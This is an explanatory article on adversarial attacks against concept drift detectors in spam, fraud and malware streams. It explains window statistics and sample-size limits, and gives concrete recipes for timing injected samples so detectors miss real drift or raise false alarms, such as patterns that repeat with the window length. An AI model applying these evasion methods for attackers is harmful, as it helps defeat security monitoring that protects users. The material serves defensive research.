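# Adversarial attacks on concept drift detectors: how timed samples in a data stream can hide a change or fake one

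## What is a drift detector, and what could an attacker want from it?

A drift detector compares recent data in a stream with earlier data and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Operators attach detectors to machine-learning models because a model learns from data from one period and then has to work on data from later ones. Spam filters, fraud checks on card payments, network intrusion detection and malware scanners all run on such streams, and some of the data in each comes from people who want the system to fail. Because the detector measures their data too, they can choose what to send and when to send it to try to keep a real change below the alarm threshold, or to set off an alarm when the legitimate source has not changed.

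### Concept drift

The change in question goes by the name of concept drift. Take a spam filter that a company trained on last year's mail. Every email is an input X (its words, sender, links and so on) with a correct label y, spam or legitimate, and the filter learns how labels go with inputs. Drift has occurred when the joint probability distribution P(X, y) at one time differs from that at another; this is the definition that Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give in their survey of 15 detection methods. Spammers bring about such a change when they start to have a language model rewrite their messages. *AURA* (2026), a paper on email threat detection, cites an evaluation in which Gmail's spam filter fell from an F1 score of 0.968 to 0.888 once a language model had rephrased the test emails. (F1 combines the share of flagged emails that deserved the flag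 with the share of bad emails that the filter caught; a perfect filter scores 1.)

A joint distribution can change in its inputs, in the relation between inputs and labels, or in both. If a company's customers begin to write shorter emails, P(X) changes, but an email with a given content is as likely to be spam as before. Researchers call this virtual drift, or sometimes covariate or data drift. If fraudsters copy the wording of genuine parcel notices, text that used to indicate a courier now often indicates a scam, so P(y | X) has changed. Researchers usually call this real drift. The term can be confusing because virtual drift is a genuine change too, and because writers on attacks also call a drift real when no attacker has faked it. The distinction between virtual and real drift matters for detection because some detectors register only changes in the inputs.

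Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. Sudden drift replaces one distribution with another at a single point in the stream. In gradual drift, samples from the old and new distributions arrive mixed. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, model the chance that sample j follows the new distribution as (j − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁), which rises from 0 at sample t₁ to 1 at sample t₂. Incremental drift passes through intermediate states, as when payment fraudsters move little by little from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots, an example from Khan and Sadaoui. Recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution, such as one seen on weekends or in the holiday season. The usual definition of drift excludes one-off outliers, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020)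 states.

### Comparing two windows

A detector can learn almost nothing about a distribution from a single email, so most detectors pool samples into windows and compare the windows. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of detectors that work without labels, divides the procedure into stages: select the data, summarise it, compute a dissimilarity, and scale that dissimilarity so that a decision can be made. The example below follows these stages for the spam filter, using invented numbers, and adds the resulting action at the end.

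1. The operator chooses a reference window, here 1,000 emails from the training period.
2. The operator chooses a current window, here the 200 most recent emails.
3. The detector computes a statistic. Suppose that it measures the length of emails, that 60% of the reference emails run to fewer than 120 words, and that only 45% of the current ones do. If the two cumulative distributions lie no further apart at any other length, the largest gap between them is 0.15. This gap is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic.
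4. The detector compares the result with a threshold. A gap of 0.15 could be large or trivial, depending on how many emails went into it, so the detector first converts it into a p-value: the probability of a gap at least this wide if both windows came from one distribution. For 1,000 and 200 samples that probability is about 0.001. With a threshold of 0.01 the detector raises an alarm.
5. The system acts on the alarm, or, if there was none, moves the windows along and repeats the comparison.

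Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, reduce drift detection to a short loop that tests the samples in each pair of windows and raises an alarm if the p-value falls below the threshold. A false alarm is a reported drift when the legitimate source has not changed, and a miss is a change in the source that the detector does not report. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues concentrate on controlling false alarms, because a drift can always be too small to detect with the number of samples available.

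The detector compares averages over time, because the samples in a window together follow the mean of the distributions that held while the window was filling. This mean may differ from the distribution at every moment in the window. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) give the example of a bell curve whose centre moves in small steps from 0 to 10 over 100 units of time. Cutting that period in half gives two windows whose averages are only about 5 apart, half the true distance between start and end. A cut near the start captures the starting distribution well and the final one poorly, and a cut near the end does the reverse. They conclude that a detector's alarm primarily reflects the choice of windows, and only at best reflects the source. Their argument concerns honest data, but it applies more strongly when an attacker decides which samples fall into which window.

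### Where the reference comes from

The current window nearly always slides along with the stream. The reference window has three common designs. Let a be the end of an initial period and l the length of the current window, which covers the interval from t to t + l.

A fixed reference stays at [0, a] and often comes from the training data, as in the methods described in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017). A growing reference covers [0, t], everything up to the current window. A sliding reference covers [t − l, t], the stretch just before the current window. Some detectors keep no reference samples and store the old distribution implicitly in a trained model, such as an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs). The detector then treats a rise in reconstruction error on new data as evidence of drift.

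The choice of reference matters a lot when the data change slowly. Suppose the share of emails with an attachment rises by half a percentage point every week, and the current window holds one week of mail. After twenty weeks, the current window differs by 10 points from a fixed reference taken in week zero, and by about 5 from a growing reference, which averages over the whole rise. It differs from a one-week sliding reference by half a point every week, so a detector that uses a sliding reference may never raise an alarm. A detector with a fixed reference keeps raising alarms after any lasting, harmless change in the mail until somebody replaces the reference. However, samples that arrive after training cannot get into a fixed reference, whereas growing and sliding references take in whatever arrives in the stream, including an attacker's samples.

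Detectors also differ in how often they repeat the comparison. An online detector moves its windows after every sample, while a block-based detector waits for a full block of samples. Of the 15 methods that Khan and Sadaoui compare, 13 work online. Using blocks saves computation but delays the alarm, and averaging over a block can hide a change that starts and ends within it.

### Detectors with labels and detectors without

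One family of detectors monitors the model's errors, and for this it needs the correct labels of at least some recent samples.

- The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the model's error rate p and its standard deviation s, and stores the values p_min and s_min from the point at which their sum was lowest. In the account in *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017), it issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3·s_min.
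- The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures how many samples lie between one error and the next. It suits gradual change better than DDM does, but Khan and Sadaoui note that noise easily leads it to false alarms.
- ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps one window of variable length and checks whether an older and a newer part of it have clearly different averages. The window grows in stable periods and shrinks under drift, as *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) explains. The method accepts any stream of numbers, though in this setting the numbers are usually the model's errors.
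- The Page-Hinkley test adds up the deviations of a value, such as the error, from its running mean. It signals a change when the sum has climbed more than a set amount above its own lowest point.

The other family compares the inputs themselves and needs no labels.

- The KS test takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, as in the example above. Detectors apply it one feature at a time, so a change in how features go together, with each feature on its own unchanged, does not register.
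- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles many features at once. A kernel function k assigns a similarity to any two samples, and the squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference window, plus the average within the current window, minus twice the average across the two. It is zero when the windows match and grows as samples come to resemble their own window more than the other.
- The population stability index, familiar from credit scoring, sorts a feature into bins and adds up (q − p)·ln(q/p) over the bins, where p and q are the shares of the reference and current windows that fall into each bin.

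Error-based detectors need labels, which cost money and arrive late, and they can't detect a change until the model's performance suffers. Input-based detectors can respond as soon as the inputs change, but they measure only P(X). A perfect copy of a parcel notice changes how often such notices arrive but not their text, so only someone who checks labels would discover that many of them are now scams. Input-based detectors also react to changes that do the model no harm. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) points out that these false alarms waste labelling effort and erode people's trust in the detector. Sethi and Kantardzic's earlier method, MD3, is a compromise that tries to ignore changes irrelevant to the classifier's decisions by counting how many unlabelled samples fall in the region where the classifier is unsure.

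### What happens after an alarm

An attacker is likely to care mainly about what the system does after an alarm. The system may stop relying on the model's predictions for the samples in question, pass them to a human, or retrain the model, and many systems combine these responses.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) model limited human checking as a security team that can inspect only the k files with the highest drift scores, with k set to 500 in most of their experiments. Unlike two-window detectors, the detectors in their study score one file at a time for its distance from the training data. The team ranks the files by score and leaves those outside the top k unexamined, even if they are far from the training data.

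An alarm can trigger retraining without human involvement. Korycki and Krawczyk explain that many detectors emit two signals, a warning and a drift signal. After a warning, the system starts collecting recent samples in a buffer and trains a new classifier on them in the background. After a drift signal, the new classifier replaces the old one. Other systems reset the model and retrain it from scratch, or replace only the parts that perform badly. In all these designs, samples that arrive around the time of an alarm have an outsized influence on the next model.

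Operators can seldom confirm that an alarm was correct. Gower-Winter and colleagues observe that real streams come without a record of when the source changed, and that better accuracy after retraining is weak evidence of drift, because retraining on fresh data often helps whether or not drift occurred. They do not discuss attackers, but their argument suggests that a faked alarm may look much like a true one in the logs.

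### The attacker's aims

Sethi and Kantardzic distinguish adversarial drift from ordinary drift in three ways. Only the malicious class changes, because the attacker has no control over legitimate users. The change depends on the deployed classifier, which the attacker first probes with test inputs to learn what gets through. The attacker also intends the change to make that classifier fail. They argue that most detectors are built on the assumption that drift is independent of the model, which is false for adversarial drift.

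The most obvious aim is to hide a change. A spammer with a new type of message wants the filter to keep using what it learned from the old type for as long as possible. The new messages must get past the classifier without causing an alarm. Yang and colleagues require both conditions, counting a malware file as a successful attack only if the classifier labels it benign and it stays out of the top k.

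An attacker may instead want to fake a change. A false alarm in a stable period can make the system discard a good model and use computing time on a worse one. It can also use up a limited budget for labels, even if the human experts spot every injected sample. Korycki and Krawczyk give the example of two competitors who analyse the same stream, where one would gain from such damage. They treat single corrupted samples and whole invented concepts as separate types of attack.

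The third aim is to shift what the model learns next. If the system retrains on the samples that the detector selects, the attacker needs their own samples to be among them. Yang and colleagues assume this in their poisoning experiments, where only the attacker's most drifted samples enter the new training set. A spammer may therefore want to avoid alarms today but trigger them while preparing next month's attack. Injected samples that contradict a genuine drift while it is under way can also make the model adapt more slowly or in the wrong direction.

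### The attacker's resources

An attacker's influence depends first on the contamination share ε, the fraction of a window's samples that come from the attacker. If legitimate samples follow a distribution P and the attacker's follow Q, the window follows (1 − ε)P + εQ. With ε = 0.05, the attacker can move the expected share of emails under 120 words, or any other proportion, by at most five percentage points. The contamination share varies widely across published attacks. Hinder and colleagues design the schedule of the whole stream, while Korycki and Krawczyk expect hostile samples to make up only a small portion of the data.

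Timing is a separate resource for an attacker. The same hundred emails can arrive in one hour or over ten weeks, and can fall into the reference window or the current one. An attacker can do a lot with few samples by controlling when they arrive, but may waste many without that control. A spammer usually decides when to send, though queues, rate limits and random sampling on the receiving side can disrupt some of that timing.

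Attackers are also limited in what a sample can contain. Malware has to keep working after its author alters it. For one of their two datasets, Yang and colleagues let the attacker change only 17 of 2,381 features, and only by increasing their values, because adding material to a file is easier than removing it without breaking the file. Labels are usually harder to control than features. Yang and colleagues also assume that the defender labels every sample in the new training set correctly, so the attacker has to use harmless files that carry a hidden pattern.

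Attacks also differ in what the attacker needs to know. Yang and colleagues give their attacker 10% of the defender's initial training data, enough to build a substitute model and practise on it. The schedules of Hinder and colleagues require the attacker to know the detector's windowing scheme, including the window lengths, but not the statistic it computes. An attacker without such information can send inputs, observe the responses and adjust. This works well against a classifier that answers every query, but a drift alarm usually goes only to the operator. The attacker would have to infer the alarm from later behaviour, for instance from a filter that suddenly starts to block a phrase it used to let through.

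### Why noise is a poor model of an attacker

Streams contain errors even without an attacker, because sensors misread and annotators mislabel. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish this noise from hostile samples by intent. Noise comes from random processes and human mistakes, while somebody designs hostile samples to do damage and escape notice. Noise tends to occur at the same rate in a statistical test's reference window and its current one, so most of it cancels in the comparison, and what remains shrinks as the windows grow. An attacker can place every sample in one window and use them all to push the statistic in the same direction. Longer windows do not reduce that effect as long as the attacker's share of the samples stays the same.

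A detector's guarantee against false alarms does not help either. It limits how often the detector raises an alarm while the stream's distribution stays constant, but a burst of injected samples changes that distribution. The test correctly detects that the two windows differ, and the error is to infer that the legitimate source has changed. Korycki and Krawczyk suggest distinguishing genuine drift from attacks by how they develop, since genuine drift should become increasingly present as the stream goes on, whereas attacks may come periodically and in small proportion. This is a reasonable starting point for a defence, but an attacker who knows of the assumption can slowly increase the proportion of injected samples and sustain it.

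## How do window size and sample count set what a detector can notice?

Two windows of email from an unchanged source never match exactly, so the operator of a drift detector has to decide how large a difference to attribute to chance. Small windows vary more from one to the next, so they need a larger allowance. An attacker can hide a change within that allowance, and its size depends mostly on how many samples the windows hold.

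### Significance level, power and delay

The significance level α, often set at 5%, is the probability that one comparison raises an alarm when both windows come from the same distribution. Detection power is the probability of an alarm when drift of a given size has occurred, and delay is the number of samples that arrive between the change and the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold increases power and shortens delay, but it also produces more false alarms, as *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) notes. Increasing power at a fixed α requires more samples or a statistic better suited to the change.

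With the KS test at the 5% level, the detector raises an alarm when the gap between two windows of n samples each exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). Quadrupling n halves this critical gap. If the windows hold n and m samples, 1/n + 1/m replaces 2/n, so lengthening only the reference window can lower the critical gap only so far. For a current window of 200 emails, the critical gap is 0.136 with 200 reference emails, 0.105 with 1,000, and 0.096 with an unlimited number.

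Longer windows react later to a sudden change, but they can detect smaller changes. Suppose the source changes suddenly, the reference window stays fixed and is as long as the current one, and the old and new distributions are 0.3 apart on the KS scale. Once k emails from the new source have arrived, they make up k/n of a current window of n emails, so the expected gap is 0.3 × k/n. This reaches the critical gap after about 91 new emails with windows of 200, 203 with windows of 1,000, and 641 with windows of 10,000. If the distributions are only 0.1 apart, the expected gap never reaches the critical one with windows of 200, but it does after about 608 new emails with windows of 1,000 and about 1,923 with windows of 10,000.

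Gradual drift prolongs the period in which old and new samples share a window. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) inserted changes at known points into seven real datasets and ran 14 detectors on them. Most detectors scored lower on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. Cerqueira and colleagues say the choice between more data and a shorter delay depends on the application.

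### Why dilution protects an attacker

Legitimate samples dilute an attacker's samples in the same way, but the attacker's share of the current window, ε, need not rise over time. Let F be the cumulative distribution of legitimate email lengths and G that of the attacker's. The mixture in the window differs from F by ε(G − F), and since F and G both lie between 0 and 1, the KS gap cannot exceed ε. It reaches ε only if some length completely separates the two groups, for instance if every injected email is longer than every legitimate one. If the injected emails have the same length distribution as the longer half of the legitimate mail, the gap is ε/2.

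The table compares the largest possible gap with the critical gap for two equal windows at the 5% level.

| Samples per window | Critical gap | 1% injected | 5% injected | 10% injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | below | below | below |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | below | below | above |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | below | above | above |

The boundary isn't sharp, because random variation can push a 5% share over the critical gap of 0.061 or keep a slightly larger share under it. As a rough guide, the critical gap falls to the injected share at about 370 samples per window for a 10% share, 1,480 for 5% and 37,000 for 1%.

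These figures assume a steady share of injected emails. If the attacker sends a fixed number in one burst, a longer window makes them harder to notice. A hundred injected emails are 10% of a window of 1,000, which is above the critical gap, but only 1% of a window of 10,000, which is below it. An operator who lengthens the windows to find steady contamination is therefore more likely to miss short bursts.

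MMD has a similar limit. The kernel turns each distribution into an average point in a space with many dimensions, and MMD is the distance between two such points. The average point of a mixture lies on the straight line between those of its parts, so a window with a share ε of injected samples lies exactly ε times as far from the reference as the injected samples would alone. Detectors usually compute the squared distance, which shrinks by a factor of ε², so a 5% share leaves 0.25% of the undiluted value. The detector loses less sensitivity than that figure implies, because the squared MMD that arises by chance falls as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the chance gap in a KS test.

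The ceiling also limits how well an attacker can hide a real drift. Injected samples can cancel at most ε of the KS gap that the drift produces, however the attacker chooses them.

### The 1/ε² rule

A test for a difference in means shows how many samples a detector needs for reliable detection. Let the injected samples lie d standard deviations from the legitimate mean. The mean of the whole window then moves by εd standard deviations. To detect this with a given power, each window needs about

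n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / (εd)²

samples, where z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. With ε = 5% and d = 2, the mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation and n is about 1,570. A share of 10% requires about 390 samples and a share of 1% about 39,200. In general the required number grows as 1/ε², so an attacker who halves their share forces the operator to collect four times as much data.

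If a company receives 200 emails a day, it needs about eight days to fill a window of 1,570 and more than six months to fill one of 39,200. With windows of 200, the test would detect the 5% share about 17% of the time. The calculation ignores the extra spread that injected samples add to the window. Allowing for it raises 1,570 to roughly 1,700.

### Detection rates on images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) measured how sample count and the share of altered data affect detection. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered test images, drew between 10 and 10,000 of them, and checked whether a two-sample test at the 5% level could tell them from unaltered images. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the data. They included noise, rotation, shifting and zooming, the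 removal of images of one class, combinations of these, and adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Rabanser and colleagues averaged their results over five random splits of the data.

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so most of the methods in the study first reduce each image to a few numbers. The best method overall ran the images through a trained classifier and compared the ten class probabilities, using one KS test per class. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so Rabanser and colleagues divided the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). For MMD, the best reduction was an autoencoder with untrained weights. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 samples because of the computation it requires. The table shows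 the percentage of shifts each of these two methods detected.

| Method | Share affected | 10 samples | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on classifier outputs | 10% | 11 | 15 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 44 | 54 | 66 |
| KS on classifier outputs | 50% | 14 | 28 | 52 | 53 | 60 | 68 | 72 | 85 |
| KS on classifier outputs | 100% | 26 | 41 | 61 | 64 | 70 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
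| MMD on autoencoder | 10% | 12 | 13 | 21 | 26 | 27 | 31 | 44 | – |
| MMD on autoencoder | 50% | 19 | 27 | 41 | 41 | 47 | 57 | 60 | – |
| MMD on autoencoder | 100% | 29 | 41 | 44 | 53 | 60 | 70 | 78 | – |

When half the images were affected, the KS method detected 52% of shifts from 50 samples. When a tenth were affected, it needed 1,000 samples to detect 54%. Reducing the affected share to a fifth of its original size therefore required 20 times as many samples for a similar detection rate. This is close to the factor of 25 expected from the 1/ε² rule, but an average over such different shifts can't confirm the rule. The rates also level off well below 100% because some shifts are barely detectable at any of these sample sizes. With 10,000 samples, the KS method detected the strongest noise every time but the weakest only 10% of the time.

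Adversarial examples fell in between. Averaged over the three shares, the KS method detected them in 43% of cases with 100 samples, 83% with 1,000 and 90% with 10,000. MMD reached 40% with 1,000. These examples targeted the image classifier and weren't designed to get past the drift test, so the results are less encouraging for a defender than they may look.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reducing an image to a few numbers maps many different images to the same result, so it is easy to construct a change in the images that leaves those numbers the same. They consider such a change very unlikely without an adversary, and write that their approach is "not put forth as a defense against worst-case adversarial attacks". They also suggest that outlier detection, which examines samples one at a time, may work better when only 10% of the data is anomalous.

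### What newer evaluations add

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this experiment with KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections of the pixels, and MMD, but they did not test the classifier outputs, which had worked best in the original. When noise affected every image, the median p-value of the raw-pixel KS test fell below 0.05 with 50 or more samples. With half the images affected it took 200 samples, and with a tenth it took 10,000. When a tenth of the images were adversarial examples, no test's median p-value fell below 0.05 at any sample size. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 samples, averaged over all three shares of affected images, both KS tests missed every adversarial shift and MMD detected 7%. Adversarial examples hardly alter the distribution of pixel values but do change the classifier's outputs, so the choice of what to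 measure can matter more than the number of samples.

The same paper also tests detectors on a much larger dataset, 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The researchers added artificial labels, changed a known fraction of them partway through, and compared each of 50 blocks of about 2.75 million rows with a fixed reference. When the change altered between 5.2% and 10.3% of all labels, a fast approximation of MMD detected 80.4% of the affected blocks and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the others. The same detector found nothing when the change altered between 0.29% and 0.57% of all labels.

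The blocks are large, so sampling error is unlikely to fully explain this failure. Pullu and colleagues set the alarm threshold from blocks without any inserted change, and one of these scored about 20 times the average, which they attribute to natural variation in the traffic. The 1/ε² rule assumes that the legitimate source stays constant. A real source varies by the hour and day, and the threshold has to allow for that however many samples the windows hold. Even a detector with millions of rows may therefore miss an attack whose effect is smaller than the usual daily variation. Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario once and present the result as a failure point of their own configuration, which leaves open whether a better detector could do more.

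When a detector monitors a model's errors, its false-alarm rate and delay also depend on the model, so published figures for one model are a poor guide to how the detector will perform with another. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran DDM on one artificial stream with gradual drift. With a Naive Bayes classifier, DDM processed 238,456 samples on average between false alarms, missed 70% of the drifts and took 2,689 samples to detect the others. With a decision tree that learns from the stream, it processed 1,408 samples on average between false alarms, missed 40% of the drifts and took 711 samples to detect the others.

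Text classifiers show a similar ordering of shifts. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests drift detection on four models that screen text for harmful content. Detection rates for adversarial shifts ranged from 68% to 85% and were the lowest, or tied for lowest, among the five kinds of shift for every model.

### Repeated testing

The 5% level applies to a single comparison, and a monitor makes many. A detector that compares two fresh windows every day raises about 18 false alarms a year from an unchanged source, and one that compares them every hour raises about 438. Testing more features also adds false alarms. If a detector tests 14 independent features daily, each at the 5% level, it raises at least one false alarm on about half of all days.

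The Bonferroni correction can cover time as well as features. Dividing the 5% significance level by 365 limits the chance of any false alarm in a year of daily tests to 5%. The correction raises the critical KS gap for windows of 1,000 samples from 0.061 to about 0.098, so even a 10% share of injected samples can barely produce a larger gap. In the example with means, the power to detect a 5% share with 1,570 samples falls from 80% to about 16%. Restoring 80% power takes about 4,330 samples per window. Moving from daily to hourly tests raises that number comparatively little, to about 5,800.

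Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when windows overlap, because an online detector then repeats almost the same test with each new sample and its false alarms tend to come in clusters. Other methods, such as CUSUM, take the sequence into account from the start. CUSUM adds up the evidence that the distribution has changed and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) cites a bound by the statistician Lorden under which the expected time between false alarms grows at least roughly as e^h, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to h. An operator can make false alarms ten times rarer by adding about 2.3 to h, though detection then takes a fixed number of extra samples. To use this version of CUSUM, the operator must know the distribution both before and after the change, and an attacker has no reason to reveal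 the latter.

A second method treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bettor's expected wealth never grows, so the chance that their wealth ever reaches 20 times the initial stake is at most 5%, no matter how often the operator checks. *What Changed?* (2026) calls repeated testing of every block invalid under continuous monitoring. It reports that such a betting method raised no false alarms but had a delay about 20% longer.

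Without correction for multiple tests, false alarms are a practical problem even over a month. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from an unchanged set of income records and counted the days with an alarm. The population stability index raised one on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 with batches of 100, on about 12 with batches of 150 and on fewer than two with batches of 200. With ten bins and a large reference, the index averages about 9/n for a batch of n records when nothing has changed. For a batch of 50 that is 0.18, close to the usual threshold of 0.2, so at least one of the 14 features is almost certain to exceed it.

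KS tests raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size. With batches of 200, they raised alarms on 30% of the drift days when Singh gradually shifted people's ages by 5 years and on 90% when the shift was 20 years. MMD missed all of these shifts, which affected only one feature. Singh credits a Bonferroni correction across features with reducing false alarms, but the counts in the tables are the same with and without it, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the correction had.

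Singh warns that frequent false alarms lead engineers to ignore a monitor or switch it off. Raising the threshold avoids this, but it also lets an attacker change the data more without triggering an alarm.

### Is drift detection ill-posed?

These calculations take the windows as given, but the gap between two windows depends on where the operator cuts the stream, as with the moving bell curve. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that this makes drift detection ill-posed, meaning roughly that the data do not determine the answer the detector is supposed to give. To cut the stream in the right place, the operator would need to know when the source changed, which is what the detector is meant to find out. A distribution that lasts for only a few samples may be impossible to detect.

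Gower-Winter and colleagues also question how useful detectors are. They compared 22 methods of classifying 11 data streams, including simple classifiers that restarted after each alarm and random forests (collections of decision trees) that retrained at fixed intervals without a detector. A forest that periodically retrained on all past data had a median rank of 3, compared with 9 for the best simple classifiers with separate detectors. An adaptive forest with built-in detectors came first with a median rank of 2, but it could update after every sample. When it had to update at the same intervals as the periodically retrained forests, at least one of those forests was more accurate than it on every stream.

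These experiments show that alarms are often a poor way to decide when to retrain. They are much weaker evidence about whether detectors notice changes, because they measure classifier accuracy. They also supply the correct label for every sample. An operator without labels can't simply retrain, and may have only an input-based detector to rely on. Retraining on a fixed schedule is also vulnerable to attack, because it takes in an attacker's samples even when no alarm occurs.

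The conceptual argument is stronger, but it does not fully show that the problem is ill-posed. Whether two windows chosen in advance come from the same distribution is a well-defined question, and a two-sample test answers it with a known false-alarm rate. To draw a conclusion about the source, the operator also has to assume that its distribution stays roughly constant for longer than a window lasts. Where this holds, detectors can be useful. Cerqueira and colleagues knew when each change occurred and could check alarms directly, which addresses the complaint that nobody can verify them. However, they first shuffled the data to remove any existing drift, so their streams satisfied the assumption by construction, whereas real streams may not.

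Even in such controlled tests, the result depends partly on the window used for scoring. Iovine and colleagues point out that a benchmark counts an alarm as correct only if it comes within a certain period after the change, and that researchers often leave the length of this period unclear. If the period is long, late or accidental alarms count as correct. A detector that uses several window lengths at once, or adapts its window as ADWIN does, depends less on one arbitrary choice, but each additional comparison needs its own allowance for false alarms.

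Gower-Winter and colleagues think drift detection currently serves the wrong purpose, not that it is pointless. They think researchers should work on where and how a stream changes as well as when.

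## How can real drift be timed so that the compared windows look alike?

A small share of injected samples can stay below the alarm threshold because of sampling error, but an attacker who controls the order in which samples arrive may not need to rely on that error. A detector that compares two windows compares averages over time, which can match even when the source changes completely. Suppose a source sends emails of type A, then type B, then type A again, and the boundary between two equally long windows falls in the middle of the B period. Both windows contain the same proportions of A and B, so their averages match regardless of how many samples each window holds.

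Hinder and colleagues give this example in their survey, which also cites theoretical work that puts the chance of such an unlucky boundary at practically zero. That estimate applies when the change occurs independently of the windows. Even when the boundary is unlucky, the proportions usually diverge once the windows move by a few emails. An attacker therefore needs to order the samples so that the averages stay equal at every position of the windows. In their paper on attacks, Hinder and colleagues prove which orders do this for the common kinds of detector and test the result in a small experiment.

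### Attacks on the distance measure

They first exclude a different kind of attack, which exploits changes that the detector's statistic doesn't reflect. Suppose half of the reference emails are long with many links, and the other half are short with few. In the current window, the long emails have few links and the short ones have many. The two windows have no type of email in common, but a KS test on either feature alone finds no change because half of the emails are still long and half still have many links.

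In their survey, Hinder and colleagues ran detectors on artificial streams of 750 samples, with 500 runs per setting. On two datasets in which only the relation between features changed, the feature-wise KS test did little better than guessing. D3, a detector that trains a classifier to tell reference samples from current ones, did no better with logistic regression, which can only separate two classes with a straight boundary. Feature-wise testing is still in use. For example, the leak detector in *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) runs a KS test on each dimension of an autoencoder's compressed data, alongside a second test based on Euclidean distance.

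An attacker can also fool detectors that pass the data through a neural network before comparing windows. Ordinary adversarial examples work here, because their small alterations lead the network to represent a new kind of input as a familiar one. Detectors that monitor a model's errors are vulnerable too, because for many types of model one can construct a drift that leaves the learned decision boundary as good as before.

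An operator can in principle rule out such attacks by choosing a distance that is zero only when two distributions are identical, such as MMD with a suitable kernel. Attacks that exploit how the windows are chosen still work against these distances.

### The condition for hidden drift

Let D_t(S) be the probability that a sample arriving at time t belongs to a set S, for instance the set of emails that have fewer than 120 words and contain a link. The main theorem of Hinder and colleagues concerns an idealised detector. It receives unlimited samples at every moment, uses a true distance, and raises an alarm if any two windows that it compares differ at all. This detector misses a drift exactly when every set S has the same average probability in both windows of every compared pair. With samples arriving at a constant rate, the condition for a pair W₁ and W₂ is

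(1/|W₁|) ∫_W₁ D_t(S) dt = (1/|W₂|) ∫_W₂ D_t(S) dt,

where |W| is the length of a window.

A true distance is zero only between identical distributions, which give every set the same probability. The probability that a window gives to a set S is the average of D_t(S) over that window, so the distance between two windows is zero only if these averages match for every S. This holds for any true distance, so an operator gains nothing by replacing one with another while keeping the same windows.

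The theorem also provides a recipe for an attack. Take any two different distributions P and Q, and a function f(t) between 0 and 1 that varies over time but has equal averages over every compared pair of windows. At time t, draw the sample from P with probability f(t) and from Q otherwise. Then

D_t(S) = Q(S) + f(t) × (P(S) − Q(S)).

For each set S, this is a stretched and shifted copy of f, so its averages over two windows are equal whenever the averages of f over them are equal. P and Q can be as far apart as the attacker likes.

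### What each kind of reference misses

Which functions f qualify depends on the windows. The results below are for a detector that moves its windows continuously along an endless stream. Here l is again the length of the current window, and a is the end of the initial period.

| Reference | Windows compared | Changes the detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding | [t − l, t] and [t, t + l] | Any change that repeats with period l |
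| Fixed | [0, a] and [t, t + l] | Any change that repeats with period l after a and has the same average as the reference |
| Growing | [0, t] and [t, t + l] | Only changes before a, followed by a constant value equal to the average up to a |

To derive the result for a sliding reference, move both windows forward by an instant. The current window gains f(t + l) and loses f(t), while the reference gains f(t) and loses f(t − l). The averages stay equal only if

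f(t + l) − f(t) = f(t) − f(t − l).

So from one window length to the next, f always changes by the same amount. If that amount were not zero, f would eventually leave the range from 0 to 1, which is impossible for a probability. Therefore f(t + l) = f(t), and f repeats with period l.

For example, a detector might compare consecutive windows of four emails while the stream repeats the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0, where 1 stands for an email from P and 0 for one from Q. Emails 1 to 4 and emails 5 to 8 then both hold 1, 1, 0, 0. One email later, both windows hold 1, 0, 0, 1. Every later pair matches too, although the source switches completely after every second email. A detector with windows of two emails would compare 1, 1 with 0, 0 and find the largest possible difference. With windows of three, the share of P differs by up to a third, and with windows of five by up to a fifth. With windows of eight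 it never differs, because the pattern also repeats every eight emails.

With a fixed reference, the average of the current window must always equal the reference average. Each email that enters the window must therefore match the one that leaves it, so the stream again repeats with period l. The pattern above meets this condition if the reference is half P and half Q, but not if it is all Q.

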